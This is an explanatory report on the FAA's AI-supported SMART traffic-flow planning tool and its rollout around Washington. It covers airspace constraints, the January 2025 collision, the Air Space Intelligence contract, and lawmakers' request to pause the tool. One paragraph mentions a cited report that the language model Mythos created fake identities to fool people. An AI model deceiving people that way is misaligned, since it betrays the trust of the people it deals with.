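# The House Democrats' request that the FAA pause its AI air traffic tool in Washington

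## What happened, and how is air traffic over Washington managed?

SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories) is an AI-supported planning tool that predicts air traffic congestion and recommends changes to flight schedules and routes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, began using it on 21 September 2026 for three airports around Washington, D.C. On 9 October, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), more than two dozen Democratic members of Congress asked the FAA and its parent agency, the Department of Transportation, to stop using the tool until they could learn more about the decision, the rollout and the plan for evaluating it. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy answered on television that controllers would always control the airspace, as Shepardson (2026) reported in *Lawmakers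 ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*. The FAA went ahead with SMART, and on 10 November extended it to the airspace of all 22 en route centers, the facilities that control aircraft between airports, according to Pope (2026) in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*.

### Separating aircraft and planning traffic

The FAA divides its work with airplanes in flight into two jobs, though people loosely call all of it "air traffic control." Much of the dispute over SMART depends on this division.

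Air traffic control in the strict sense means keeping individual aircraft safely apart by giving pilots instructions, which controllers do by radio, minute by minute. The FAA's order for controllers makes preventing collisions the system's primary purpose and ranks moving traffic quickly below it, as the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, notes in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

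Traffic flow management means planning, hours or minutes ahead, how many flights will use an airport or a piece of airspace, so that demand stays within capacity. SMART is a tool for the employees who do this planning, who are called traffic management specialists or, at many facilities, coordinators. They do not direct individual aircraft. A planning error usually causes a delay or leaves a controller with more airplanes on the screen than is comfortable, while a controller's error can put two airplanes on a collision course within seconds.

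Three kinds of facility keep aircraft apart. A tower handles the runways, the taxiways and the few miles of air around the airport. An approach facility, or TRACON (terminal radar approach control), handles aircraft climbing away from airports or descending towards them, generally within 30 to 50 miles and below 10,000 feet. En route centers handle the rest, and each covers a large area. *A Two-Hour Equipment Failure at One FAA Facility Grounded Flights* (de Vries, 2026) reports that when equipment failed at the Minneapolis center on 6 August 2026, controllers there lost radar and radio for about two hours and delays spread across nine states.

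Planners work in many of the same buildings. The FAA's national command center in Virginia oversees them, monitors traffic nationwide, and orders measures that affect many facilities at once.

### One flight into Reagan National

Suppose an airline has an evening flight from Chicago to Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. The airline starts planning months ahead because federal rules allow at most 67 takeoffs and landings an hour at Reagan National, and it needs a reservation, or slot, for each one. On the day of the flight, planners compare the expected arrivals with the airport arrival rate, which is the number of landings the airport can accept in an hour with a given runway and weather. In January 2026, Reagan National's rate in good weather was 30. If too many flights are due at once, planners can respond in several ways while the airplane is still in Chicago.

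The bluntest measure is a ground stop, which bars a group of flights, such as all flights to one airport or all flights by one airline, from taking off until the FAA lifts the order. Aircraft already in the air keep flying. When American Airlines' computers failed on 28 July 2026, the command center barred the airline and its regional affiliates from taking off anywhere in the country, as Berrien reported in *FAA Forced To Ground All American Airlines Flights*. The outage lasted less than an hour and did not affect flights that had already left, according to the Washington Examiner's *FAA briefly grounds all American Airlines flights over IT outage* (2026).

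The FAA halted departures across the country on 13 November, three days after it extended SMART nationwide. It was the first nationwide stop since January 2023, according to PBS News' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover* (2026). Sources cited in CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026) blamed an update to the network that connects the air traffic control system. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* that the agency had ruled out SMART as the cause.

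A ground delay program is gentler. Planners give each flight bound for the crowded airport a later departure time, spaced so that airplanes arrive no faster than the airport can land them. The Chicago flight then waits at its gate, where it burns little fuel, instead of circling over Virginia. A reroute sends the flight along a different, usually longer path around a storm or crowded airspace. Delays tend to outlast the measures that cause them. After the Minneapolis ground stop ended in August, arrivals still faced an average delay of roughly 90 minutes, according to AeroCorner's *An FAA Equipment Outage and Northeast Storms Grounded Over 1,000 US Flights*.

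Once the flight is allowed to leave, controllers hand it from one facility to the next. The Chicago tower clears the takeoff, Chicago's approach facility guides the climb, and en route centers direct the airplane east. The last of these, Washington Center, hands it to Potomac TRACON, the approach facility for the capital. Traffic for Reagan National enters Potomac's airspace in five streams, which its controllers must merge for landing. About five nautical miles from the airport, they hand the airplane to the tower, which clears it to land.

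Arrivals and departures share the main runway at Reagan National, so the tower can send a departure off only if the next arrival is far enough out. Facilities agree on the gap between arrivals as a number of "miles in trail", and the tower asks for four miles at the runway threshold when it needs the extra room. Metering, which the FAA calls time-based flow management, spaces aircraft earlier, and by time rather than distance. Software gives each aircraft a time to cross a certain point, so an orderly queue forms well before the airport.

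The Transportation Department says this planning happens too late, because staff react to bottlenecks they could have predicted, and that they collect weather and airport capacity data from separate systems, screens and spreadsheets. The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* adds that airlines and the agency often plan from different data, so they may discover a conflict only when a flight is at the gate, taxiing or airborne. The agencies are arguing for their own product, but the duties of the traffic management coordinator in the Reagan National tower, which the NTSB reproduced, give their arguments some support. Those duties include joining telephone conferences, posting restrictions that other facilities request, and entering delays and other data into several record systems.

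### The Washington airspace

Three large airports share the airspace around Washington. Reagan National is about three nautical miles south of downtown, Washington Dulles International is west of the city in Virginia, and Baltimore/Washington International is northeast in Maryland. Federal law keeps most long-distance flights out of Reagan National, and Dulles handles much of that traffic.

Reagan National is the most constrained of the three airports. It has water on three sides and no room to expand, yet annual airline operations at its tower rose from 175,224 in 1991 to 294,312 in 2024. Air taxis, private aircraft and military airplanes made up 43.8% of its instrument flights by airplane in 2007 but only 1.3% by 2025. The larger jets that replaced them often cannot use the shorter runways, so a growing share of the traffic needs the longest one. In a 2023 article that the NTSB cites, the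 local airports authority called that runway the busiest in America and said it averaged 819 operations a day.

Security rules further restrict the airspace. Every aircraft within about 30 nautical miles of Washington must be identifiable to the authorities. Within about 15 miles of Reagan National, almost no non-government flights are allowed except scheduled airline flights to and from that airport. Military, police and medical helicopters cross the same area on charted low-level routes, some of which follow the Potomac River close to the airliners' approach paths.

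All of this leaves Potomac TRACON little space to absorb a surge. Its controllers told investigators that they could not hold aircraft bound for Reagan National the way other facilities can. They sometimes turned an airplane away from the airport and back again to open a gap, a technique they called "tromboning".

Potomac TRACON is the fourth-largest approach facility in the country. It handles all three Washington-area airports along with Richmond, Charlottesville and several military bases, so a fault there can disrupt the whole region. Equipment failed there on 13 March 2026 and again on 27 March. The failures forced staff to evacuate, put some of them in hospital, and grounded or delayed flights, according to the Office of Rep. McClellan's *McClellan Joins DMV Colleagues in Raising Alarm Over Safety and Maintenance Issues* (2026). In April, ten members of Congress from Virginia and Maryland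 wrote to the FAA to ask for the specific causes and for any plan to keep traffic moving if equipment failed again.

### The January 2025 collision

On the evening of 29 January 2025, American Airlines flight 5342, a regional jet, collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter about half a mile southeast of Reagan National, and both fell into the Potomac. All 64 people on the airplane and all three on the helicopter died, making it the deadliest American air disaster in more than two decades.

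The NTSB determined the probable cause a year later. Its report, *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, lists the FAA's failures first. The agency had put a helicopter route close to a runway approach path, had not regularly reviewed such routes, and had not acted on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision. The air traffic system also relied too heavily on visual separation, in which a pilot reports seeing another aircraft and takes over responsibility for avoiding it. The board also attributed the collision to the helicopter crew, which did not keep clear of the jet and was flying above the route's maximum altitude, and to the tower team, which lost track of the situation under a heavy workload. One controller was handling both the helicopters and the airplanes on the main runway.

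The board listed traffic flow management among the contributing factors but did not include it in the probable cause. It cited an "unsustainable airport arrival rate", growing traffic with a changing mix of aircraft, and airline scheduling, which together strained the tower's staff and gradually reduced safety.

On the night of the accident, the tower had asked Potomac TRACON for four miles between arrivals from 8:15 p.m. Of the 16 airplanes that landed between then and the accident, nine came in closer than that, and departures were waiting on the ground. The controller asked arriving pilots to switch to the shorter runway 33 to open a gap on the main runway, as controllers at Reagan National routinely did in this situation. The crew ahead of flight 5342 declined, and the crew of flight 5342 accepted. The approach to runway 33 crosses the helicopter route along the east bank of the river,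 where the two aircraft collided. With better spacing, the controller might have had no reason to ask. But the next airplane to use runway 33 would still have crossed the helicopter route, which is a good reason for the board to have put the route first.

In May 2023, Potomac TRACON asked the FAA to cut the arrival rate from 36 an hour to 32 in the conditions that later prevailed on the night of the accident. The tower's operations manager told the NTSB that district management had called the request "too political" and told staff to drop it. San Diego, with a similar runway layout, had a rate of 24 an hour. Metering software had been available at Potomac TRACON for at least ten years, and controllers were trained to use it, but the FAA had never turned it on because of budget and priorities. Airlines made the flow problem worse by bunching their slots around the same half hours.

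After the accident, the FAA lowered the arrival rate to 30. It began limited use of metering in October 2025 and expected to have it fully working by March 2026. The board also recommended limiting airline operations at Reagan National in each half hour, reassessing the arrival rate, and publishing a review of spacing agreements at other busy towers.

This history is relevant to SMART in two ways. First, flow planning clearly can affect safety at Reagan National, because poor spacing adds to controllers' work and pushes them towards riskier workarounds. Second, FAA staff had identified the overload before the collision and proposed a remedy, which their superiors rejected, so a lack of forecasts was hardly the agency's problem.

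Congress helps determine how busy Reagan National is. Regulation sets 60 of the airport's 67 hourly slots, and a statute adds the other seven. Many members of Congress also fly through the airport. In May 2025, 19 House members, including the Republican William Timmons, asked for an independent review of the airspace that would cover whether the airport had more flights than it could handle, according to the Office of Rep. Subramanyam (2025). Two of them, Don Beyer and Jamie Raskin, later signed the October letter.

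### Too few controllers, and money for new equipment

The FAA is also short of controllers. It employed 13,164 at the end of fiscal year 2025, about 6% fewer than a decade earlier, according to *Air Traffic Control Workforce* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Traffic grew while the workforce shrank, and controllers now guide more than 80,000 flights a day. The GAO attributed the decline to lapses in government funding in the 2010s and the COVID-19 pandemic, which slowed hiring and increased departures. It said a shortage of controllers can cause flight delays or cancellations and "could impact safety".

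Hiring has risen every year since 2021, but recruiting and training controllers is slow. The GAO found that only about 2% of applicants qualify and complete the training. Some controllers also quit after the autumn 2025 government shutdown left them unpaid for weeks, according to CP24's *FAA slashes hiring target* (2026).

The Reagan National tower had 25 certified controllers available for duty on the night of the collision. In January 2026 it had 20, against an authorized 30. Its planning desk was supposed to have three traffic management coordinators, but the NTSB found two in post, neither available to work in the rotation, and two more in training. Eight months later the FAA introduced a new planning tool for the airport.

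In May 2026 the FAA published a workforce plan that it said would "erase the longstanding staffing shortage" (FAA, 2026). The plan closes part of the gap by lowering the staffing target. CP24 reported that the agency now says it needs fewer controllers than it had forecast, because automated scheduling and a new staffing model will make better use of the ones it has. The plan also relies on AI to improve routing and traffic flow, according to *FAA Cuts Certified Controller Targets in Latest Plan* (Lynch, 2026). A lower target will not relieve controllers on shift unless the new tools save them work.

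Congress gave the FAA $12.5 billion to modernize air traffic control in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025. Much of the program is hardware. The FAA is working with 52 vendors on more than 4,600 sites, replacing the switches that carry controllers' voice traffic and putting new displays into more than 400 facilities. The lawmakers who signed the October letter called modernization urgent. In April, the ten Virginia and Maryland members who wrote about the failures at Potomac TRACON asked how much the FAA had spent on repairing and modernizing that facility since the money became available.

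## What is SMART, and how does it produce its recommendations?

SMART is a cloud-based program that uses about 200 streams of data on flights, weather and air traffic facilities to make forecasts and recommend changes, which FAA staff accept or reject. This description comes from an FAA fact sheet and press releases, which give a fair idea of what data SMART uses and who receives its output but include very little about how it calculates its forecasts and recommendations.

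### From data to recommendation

The FAA has publicly named only some of the 200 streams. Its fact sheet lists airline schedules, weather, airport capacity, airspace conditions and "operational constraints". *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) adds traffic volumes, flight paths and controller staffing. Some of these data describe demand, meaning how many flights are expected to use an airport or section of airspace at a given time, and the rest describe capacity, meaning how many it can handle. Staffing affects capacity because a center short of controllers may have to accept fewer aircraft even in clear weather.

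The next step is to forecast where each flight will be and when. For the Chicago flight from the previous section, the schedule gives a departure time, and the route, speed and wind determine when it will enter each center's airspace and reach Reagan National. A computer can work this out for every flight that day and count how many will be in the same place in the same hour. According to Bloomberg Law's *FAA Taps Air Space Intelligence for AI Traffic Control Tool* (2026), the developer built two tools for the FAA. One maps trajectories from schedules, live aircraft positions and weather. The other, which appears to be SMART, finds congestion or possible conflicts and offers solutions.

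A problem exists wherever forecast demand exceeds forecast capacity. The FAA calls the problems SMART finds "potential conflicts", an unfortunate term because controllers use "conflict" for two aircraft on course to pass too close to each other. Transportation Secretary Duffy encouraged that reading in April 2026. The Air Current, an aviation news service, reported him saying that a controller would get a notice, up to two hours before a conflict, to change one airplane's path slightly. When FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford announced the contract in June, he instead described "thousands of scheduling conflicts" that end up as delays.

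Bedford's meaning fits the tool better. A jet covers roughly eight nautical miles a minute, so one that takes off ten minutes late will be about 80 nautical miles from its forecast position. With delays like that, no planner could reliably predict a near miss two hours ahead, but the number of arrivals in a given hour would hardly change.

SMART then produces a recommendation, such as a later departure or a different route, along with charts and maps of the data behind it. It updates its forecasts and recommendations as conditions change during the day.

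FAA specialists in Washington study SMART's output and forward recommendations to the command center in Warrenton, Virginia, according to Ryan. The recommendations then go to individual air traffic facilities, where local managers decide whether to carry them out. In its fact sheet and its release on the contract, the FAA did not specify how long staff have to decide, whether their screens show how uncertain a forecast is, or what happens when an airline disagrees. The FAA expects airlines to see the same information as its own planners and to "agree on" routes and departure times with them, but airlines with the same information can still disagree about which flight to delay.

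### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. An airport normally lands 30 flights an hour. A storm cuts that to 20 an hour for two hours, during which airlines have scheduled 30 arrivals an hour. The third hour is quiet, with 10 arrivals due and the full capacity of 30 restored. A simple formula tracks the flights left waiting at the end of each hour:

new backlog = old backlog + demand − capacity, never below zero

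The backlog is 0 + 30 − 20 = 10 flights in the first hour, 10 + 30 − 20 = 20 in the second, and 20 + 10 − 30 = 0 in the third, when the airport catches up. Suppose instead that planners see the storm coming and move ten flights from each of the first two hours into the third, before any of them takes off.

| Hour | Capacity | Arrivals as scheduled | Backlog | Arrivals after moving 20 flights | Backlog |
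|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 30 | 0 |

Rearranging the flights removes the backlog but leaves the total delay at 30 hours. Ten flights now arrive two hours late and ten arrive one hour late. Under the original schedule, if arrivals come evenly, the backlog averages 5 flights in the first hour, 15 in the second and 10 in the third, which also adds up to 30 hours. The total stays the same because the new schedule does not increase the number of airplanes the runway can land each hour.

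Under the original schedule, up to 20 airplanes circle or fly detours near the airport and take up controllers' attention, unless planners step in. Moving the flights means those airplanes wait at their gates instead, which helps a good deal around Washington because Potomac TRACON has so little room to hold arrivals.

The move also changes which flights are delayed. In the original queue, almost all of the 70 flights are a little late, and none waits more than 40 minutes. After the move, 20 flights take all of the delay and the other 50 are on time. Planners could instead spread the delay by holding many flights at the gate for a short time, as a ground delay program does. A person has to choose between these outcomes, either directly or by writing software to do it.

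All of this depends on the forecast being correct. Suppose the storm clears after one hour, when planners can no longer bring the moved flights forward. The second hour then has 20 arrivals and room for 30. The formula gives 0 + 20 − 30 = −10, which becomes zero because an airport cannot save an unused landing slot for later. The moved flights still add up to 30 hours of delay. If planners had left the schedule alone, the total would have been 17.5 hours. If the storm lasts into the third hour, ten flights are waiting at the end of that hour whether or not planners moved anything.

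A planning tool can therefore reduce total delay in two main ways. It can forecast capacity more accurately, so that planners hold fewer flights for storms that never arrive. It can also find unused capacity, for example by sending flights through emptier airspace. The second is part of the official case for SMART. In *MODERN SKIES* (2026), a release on the contract, the FAA criticized the current operation for not identifying or taking advantage of "large amounts of available airspace."

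### The first use and the planned uses

The FAA planned to start SMART on a narrow job, rescheduling flights that bad weather had cancelled, and later to have it coordinate schedules and trajectories before departure, Shepardson reported in October. The two jobs carry different risks. Rescheduling finds new places for flights that have already lost theirs, so a bad forecast wastes a chance to recover. Coordinating before departure uses forecasts of trouble to change plans for flights that are still on time, so a bad forecast delays people who would otherwise have been on time.

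In June, FAA adviser Steve Fulton also described a limit by altitude, telling a safety conference that the first deployment would focus on en route airspace at 24,000 feet and above, according to *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September* (Ryan, 2026). Fulton called this a "bounded introduction", and the agency still had to define key details of what the software would do, as CAPA's *US FAA remains on track for SMART software deployment* reported. That limit would exclude the crowded low airspace around Reagan National, but SMART would still affect traffic there, because a flight that leaves Chicago half an hour late also reaches Washington half an hour late.

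By the time SMART launched in September, the FAA was describing its scope by naming three airports. In November, the agency credited SMART with helping to reroute 180 flights, which is a different task from rescheduling cancelled ones. Either the tool's use had expanded beyond its original task within seven weeks, or the early description was incomplete.

Officials have given very different accounts of how far ahead SMART looks. In April, Duffy gave an example of up to two hours. *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the FAA spoke at the launch of changes hours or days in advance. According to the June release, SMART would identify delays "days, weeks, and even months in advance", and FLYING's *Get SMART* reported that Transportation Department officials envisioned predictions up to six months ahead.

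These accounts are compatible if they refer to separate tasks. Nobody can forecast a thunderstorm over Virginia six months ahead, but airlines publish schedules months ahead, and a computer with little AI can easily find the half hours when they have scheduled more flights than an airport can land. That kind of bunching was one of the problems at Reagan National before the 2025 collision. To fix it, airlines would have to give up popular times, either voluntarily or because the government makes them.

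### What is public about the AI

The FAA's fact sheet describes the technology only as "using AI". Other descriptions are only slightly more specific. Reuters referred to "predictive analytics", a loose term for using past and present data to estimate what will happen. According to Ryan, the FAA described AI and cloud computing at the June conference as ways to improve its trajectory predictions. The Next Web (2026) reported in April that SMART uses "high-fidelity 4D modelling", which in aviation normally means predicting where an aircraft will be in three dimensions, and when. Duffy called the tool essentially "dumb AI".

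None of this identifies the kind of model SMART uses. The forecasting part could be a machine-learning model trained on past flights, a physical simulation of aircraft and wind, or a combination of the two. The part that recommends changes could be ordinary mathematical optimization, in which software searches possible schedules for the one that scores best under fixed rules. Airlines and planners have used such methods for decades, and many engineers would not call them AI.

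The FAA's fact sheet and its release on the contract do not disclose what data the developer used to train the models, how often the models' forecasts have been right, or how the software weighs one airline's delay against another's. That weighting matters to every carrier, as the example above shows. The lawmakers' October letter (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026) complained of "little transparency" about how the agency had tested the AI systems underlying SMART.

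No published description of SMART shows that it uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The FAA describes it as forecasting traffic and proposing times and routes, which does not require a language model. Duffy's "dumb AI" remark on television also suggests that SMART does not use one, though it was not a technical description. A language model could still have a minor role, such as summarizing a recommendation in plain English, and the FAA has not publicly ruled that out.

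The lawmakers justified their concern partly by citing news of AI cybersecurity incidents, including a report that Anthropic's Mythos, a language model, had created fake identities to fool people. A forecasting model can't deceive people this way. It fails by producing a wrong number, perhaps because its training data lacked a particular combination of weather and traffic. The Mythos incident is therefore weak evidence about SMART unless SMART contains a similar model. The lawmakers' request for test results does not depend on this comparison, since a wrong number can also cause trouble.

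### SMART and the FAA's existing software

SMART supplements the FAA's flow management software. The replacement for that software is a separate product under the same contract, and it is easy to confuse with SMART because their descriptions are similar.

The existing software is the Traffic Flow Management System (TFMS), which planners at the command center and elsewhere use to set up ground delay programs, reroutes and similar measures. Bedford has said the current technology is "decades-old and struggling with performance and maintainability issues", according to the FAA. Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS) will replace it, collecting the traffic data and becoming the command center's main system. The agency has worked towards FMDS for years and issued its third market survey for it in August 2023, according to the FAA's *Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS)*.

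FMDS is supposed to do the same work as TFMS, but faster and more reliably. It is also meant to show traffic, weather and current restrictions on one display, which may matter as much as the forecasts. *User Feedback-Informed Interface Design for Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS)* (Abdulhak, Carvette et al., 2024), a paper from the University of Michigan and Delta Air Lines, described the lack of an interface designed around its users as "a key technical gap".

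The FAA describes SMART as an enhancement within FMDS. FMDS supplies data on aircraft positions and trajectories, which SMART uses to recommend changes before departure. Their roles overlap, because the FAA says FMDS also has predictive modeling that can reroute flights around severe weather.

The order of events is also odd, since the FAA began using the enhancement while TFMS was still running at the command center. In its fact sheet, the agency calls SMART a "planning layer" that works alongside existing systems, which likely explains the overlap. SMART probably runs beside the old software for now, and the FAA will connect it more closely to FMDS as that system arrives. Guisbond reported for The Air Current that an FAA official expected full implementation of SMART by the end of 2028.

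Compared with existing tools, SMART could provide an earlier warning, based on more data and visible to everyone at once. A ground delay program already relies on a forecast of how many flights an airport will be able to land, and another existing program lets airlines state their preferred routes before departure. Airways Magazine's *FAA's SMART Rollout Targets Congestion Before Aircraft Leave the Gate* therefore overstates the difference when it argues that existing measures share out a shortage that already exists, while SMART is meant to prevent one. The FAA's similar contrast between reacting and predicting is also overstated. The value of SMART's warnings depends on how much more accurate its forecasts are than those from TFMS, and the FAA's fact sheet and contract release don't compare the two.

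### The contract and the competition

The Air Current revealed the project on 17 April 2026, reporting that the FAA was "quietly developing" the software, that Bedford was personally leading the effort, and that the agency had brought in three companies to compete. The companies were Palantir, a large American data analysis company; Thales, a French aerospace and defense group; and Air Space Intelligence, a Boston startup. Duffy acknowledged the work the same day without naming it.

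In May, Thales and Air Space Intelligence told reporters that the aim was to reduce delays and ease controllers' work by making better use of information such as airline schedules. Palantir declined to comment (Ogozalek and Pawlyk, 2026, *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence*).

The FAA announced on 22 June that Air Space Intelligence had won the contract. It runs for 12 years and is worth $875 million, according to Reuters' *US FAA taps ASI for software overhaul to improve flight schedules* (2026). That averages about $73 million a year. The contract pays for both SMART and FMDS, which is the larger part of the job, though people often quote the full sum as the price of SMART alone. It is also unclear whether the money comes from the $12.5 billion Congress approved in 2025. Officials had said they would need additional funds for the software side of modernization, and the FAA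 has estimated that completing the whole overhaul will cost about $20 billion more, according to Bloomberg Government's *Palantir, Thales Among Companies Competing on FAA AI Tool* (2026).

The FAA put SMART into use on 21 September, 13 weeks after announcing the contract in June. That is very fast for a government system, but the company had been working on the project since at least April as a competitor for the contract, and it had sold related software to airlines for years.

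### Flyways, the developer's airline product

That software is Flyways AI. Alaska Airlines worked closely with the company to build it and became its first airline customer in 2021. *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026) describes how the airline uses it. Alaska's dispatchers, who plan routes and follow flights from an office near Seattle, see traffic, weather and winds in one place. Flyways forecasts conditions along the way and suggests routes that may be more efficient. The dispatcher compares the options and chooses one. Delta Air Lines, United Airlines, the U.S. Army and the Air Force have since become customers.

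Alaska says Flyways saves it tens of thousands of hours in the air and roughly a million gallons of fuel a year. The airline operates about 1,500 flights a day, so that is less than two gallons per flight. The two figures are also hard to reconcile. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000 hours, Alaska saved no more than 50 gallons for each hour of flying it avoided, while the FAA's first figures for SMART imply nearly 480 gallons an hour. Alaska may count the hours differently. Both numbers come from the airline, and Rose cites no independent measurement. A proper test would compare flights that followed Flyways' suggestions with similar flights that did not.

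Five years of daily use at Alaska Airlines is some evidence in the technology's favor. The airline's dispatchers were skeptical at first, but a manager there told Rose that they came round fairly quickly once they saw results. Phillip Buckendorf, who co-founded and runs Air Space Intelligence, has said that one of the hardest parts is getting people who have worked from static displays for 10 or 20 years to work from a prediction. In the FAA's announcement, he called the company's technology "commercially proven".

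However, the software is proven for airline dispatching, which is a different job. Some skeptics doubt that it can scale up to all of American airspace, the busiest and most complex in the world. The need to balance competing airlines may be a bigger problem than scale. A dispatcher at Alaska Airlines looks for the best route for an Alaska flight and can mostly leave the consequences for other airlines to the FAA, which has to weigh every airline's flights against each other. If a storm blocks one route and every dispatcher receives the same good alternative, that route fills up, and someone must decide who gets it. Delta, United and Alaska, whose flights will be among those competing, are also the developer's customers.

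## How was SMART launched, and who was consulted?

The FAA met with airlines almost weekly for about three months before it began using SMART around Washington on 21 September 2026. Critics say the agency's front-line staff heard about the launch only days ahead, or not at all. Much of what the public knows about those months comes from sources whom reporters and lawmakers have not named.

### From the June schedule to launch day

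On 19 June, three days before the FAA announced the contract, Ryan reported that the agency was planning a first "operational demonstration" of SMART for September. Officially, the FAA committed only to fall 2026, according to Airways Magazine's *FAA Prepares to Field SMART in Washington in First Operational Deployment*. A demonstration can mean running new software alongside the real operation without acting on its output. The FAA went further in September by letting its staff act on SMART's recommendations from the first day, though in what the agency called a limited mode.

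FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford presented the plan to airlines and Congress shortly before the launch. On 10 September he met the chief executives of major passenger airlines, as Shepardson (2026) reported in *US FAA head meets with airline CEOS*. On 15 September he told a House appropriations subcommittee that SMART predicts congestion earlier and adjusts flights' departure times, routes, and arrival times at certain points along the way.

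The public learned the launch date from the press. On Thursday 17 September, The Wall Street Journal, citing government and industry officials, reported that the FAA was preparing to launch SMART around Washington as soon as the following Monday. On Friday, the last working day before the launch, other outlets repeated the news, including Scripps News in *FAA set to roll out AI air traffic tool at Washington-area airports* (2026). According to Airways Magazine, neither the FAA nor the developer, Air Space Intelligence, had announced the launch by then.

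Bedford and Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy unveiled the tool on Monday 21 September, and the FAA began using it the same day. The agency stressed that staff would review every recommendation and that the tool could not replace controllers or take control of an aircraft (Belmore, 2026, *Beyer calls on FAA to suspend AI-supported air traffic tool*).

The FAA planned to extend SMART to other parts of the country over several months. Bedford had also said that 90 days of testing would come before any wider rollout, according to Raw Story's *Mass airline 'freak out' revealed after Trump FAA's spiffy new tool* (2026). Counted from the launch, those 90 days would have ended on 20 December.

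### What worried the airlines

Three days before the launch, Politico published Oriana Pawlyk's *Inside airlines' panic as FAA pushed new AI tool*, which relied on unnamed industry officials. The near-weekly meetings must have begun at about the time the FAA awarded the contract. After these meetings, airlines still did not know whether they could opt out of SMART, whether they had to train staff on it, or whether controllers would use it. One official said people had been "freaking out". The October letter quotes the article's statement that industry officials did not think the tool was "ready to immediately transform flight operations".

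Whether airlines can opt out determines how far SMART is advisory for them. The FAA calls the tool's output recommendations because FAA staff can turn them down. Airlines may not have that choice. They already have to follow ground delay programs, and if FAA managers put a SMART proposal into effect in the same way, airlines will have to follow that too. But if airlines could opt out freely, each would gain by refusing a delay and leaving it to its competitors.

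Training was a practical worry. When a dispatcher receives a new departure time, the airline has to check whether the crew will still be within its legal working hours, whether the airplane can make its next flight, and how many passengers will miss connections. The airlines needed to know in advance who would receive SMART's proposals, in what form, and how quickly they had to answer.

They also feared that the FAA would use SMART to push more cancellations and schedule changes on them to relieve bottlenecks. This fear was reasonable because the FAA's fact sheet, *SMART One Pager*, sets a goal of "zero delays at the start of the day", and cancelling flights is one way to reduce delays. In the storm example from the previous section, cancelling the 20 flights instead of moving them would cut the total delay from 30 hours to zero, but 20 planeloads of passengers would need other seats. No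 public evidence shows that SMART favors cancellations. But airlines that could not find out whether they could opt out were unlikely to know how the software weighs cancellations against delays.

Politico reported that the panic eased once FAA officials told the industry they would limit the tool's use at first. It is unclear whether the officials reduced the scope because the airlines objected, or only explained a limit they had already planned. The dates fit the second explanation at least as well, since the June mention of a "bounded introduction" and the Reuters report that the tool would start with cancelled flights both came before Politico's article. But Bedford's testimony on 15 September suggested a much broader tool. If the limit was always planned, the FAA held three months of meetings without making it clear.

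Bedford has also said that SMART is not meant to "nationalise" airline schedules, according to CAPA's *FAA Administrator*. That addresses the fear of government control, but a tool can leave scheduling to the airlines and still change many flights on the day they operate.

The FAA's launch announcement included praise from the chief executives of United, Delta, American and Southwest and from the head of Airlines for America, the industry's trade group, Belmore reported. This does not necessarily contradict the concerns Politico heard three days earlier. The officials who raised them may have been closer to daily operations than the chief executives were, and the limited start had addressed some of their concerns. Still, the praise is weak evidence that the airlines were satisfied, because they all depend on the FAA, and United and Delta are also customers of the company that built SMART.

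### What controllers and planners knew

Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat whose Virginia district includes Reagan National, made the most serious claims about FAA staff. On launch day he said he had just learned that controllers had no say in SMART's design and received no training on it before the FAA adopted it at local airports. He did not name his source. He also said controllers had been told that SMART could adjust schedules and potentially routes, so they apparently knew something about it.

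In the October letter, published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, the lawmakers wrote that they had heard from "several sources", also unnamed, that front-line aviation safety workers learned of the rollout "mere days in advance or not at all" and had no time to learn how the system worked. Beyer helped lead the letter, so it may rely on some of the same sources as his account and does not independently confirm it. The lawmakers also wrote that they did not know of any efforts to train staff. This is a weaker claim than Beyer's, because the FAA could have trained people without telling Congress.

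The Transportation Department and the FAA talked mainly about who would be in charge. "It's always going to be a human that manages the airspace in America," Duffy said at the launch event (Wilkinson, 2026, *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*). Bedford made the same point. Their assurance is relevant, but it does not address who helped design the tool, when staff heard about it or what training they received. Belmore asked the FAA to respond to Beyer's statement but published that afternoon without a reply.

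The leadership of the controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), knew of the project and liked its purpose five months before the launch. Ryan reported that the union's president, Nick Daniels, said in April that "humans will separate airplanes" and that what had been missing was a system to help manage the national airspace before the day begins. But Daniels was speaking two months before the FAA chose a developer, and his support for the idea doesn't show that the union helped design the product. NATCA appears to have made no public statement at the launch, either to support Beyer's claims or to reject them.

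Beyer's complaint was about controllers, but traffic management specialists need training more, because they work with SMART's recommendations and have to judge whether a forecast is good enough to justify delaying a flight. A controller at Potomac TRACON who never opens the program will notice it only as a change in the traffic, much like any other restriction.

Public accounts of the launch do not distinguish planners from controllers, and the letter's phrase "frontline aviation safety workers" could cover both. If the FAA gave its planners only a few days' notice, they started using the tool in real operations when they hardly knew it, which would be a serious failing. If the phrase refers only to controllers, the failing is smaller, though controllers would still benefit from knowing why the traffic reaching them had changed.

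The Reagan National tower was short of planners. Specialists elsewhere studied SMART's output first, which should have spared the tower some work, but tower managers still had to decide whether to accept the output that reached them.

The airlines' confusion gives the critics a little independent support. Three days before the launch, airline officials were unsure whether controllers would use SMART at all. If the FAA had spent weeks training controllers on it, the airlines would probably have heard. But the FAA may never have intended controllers to use the program, in which case it had no reason to train them.

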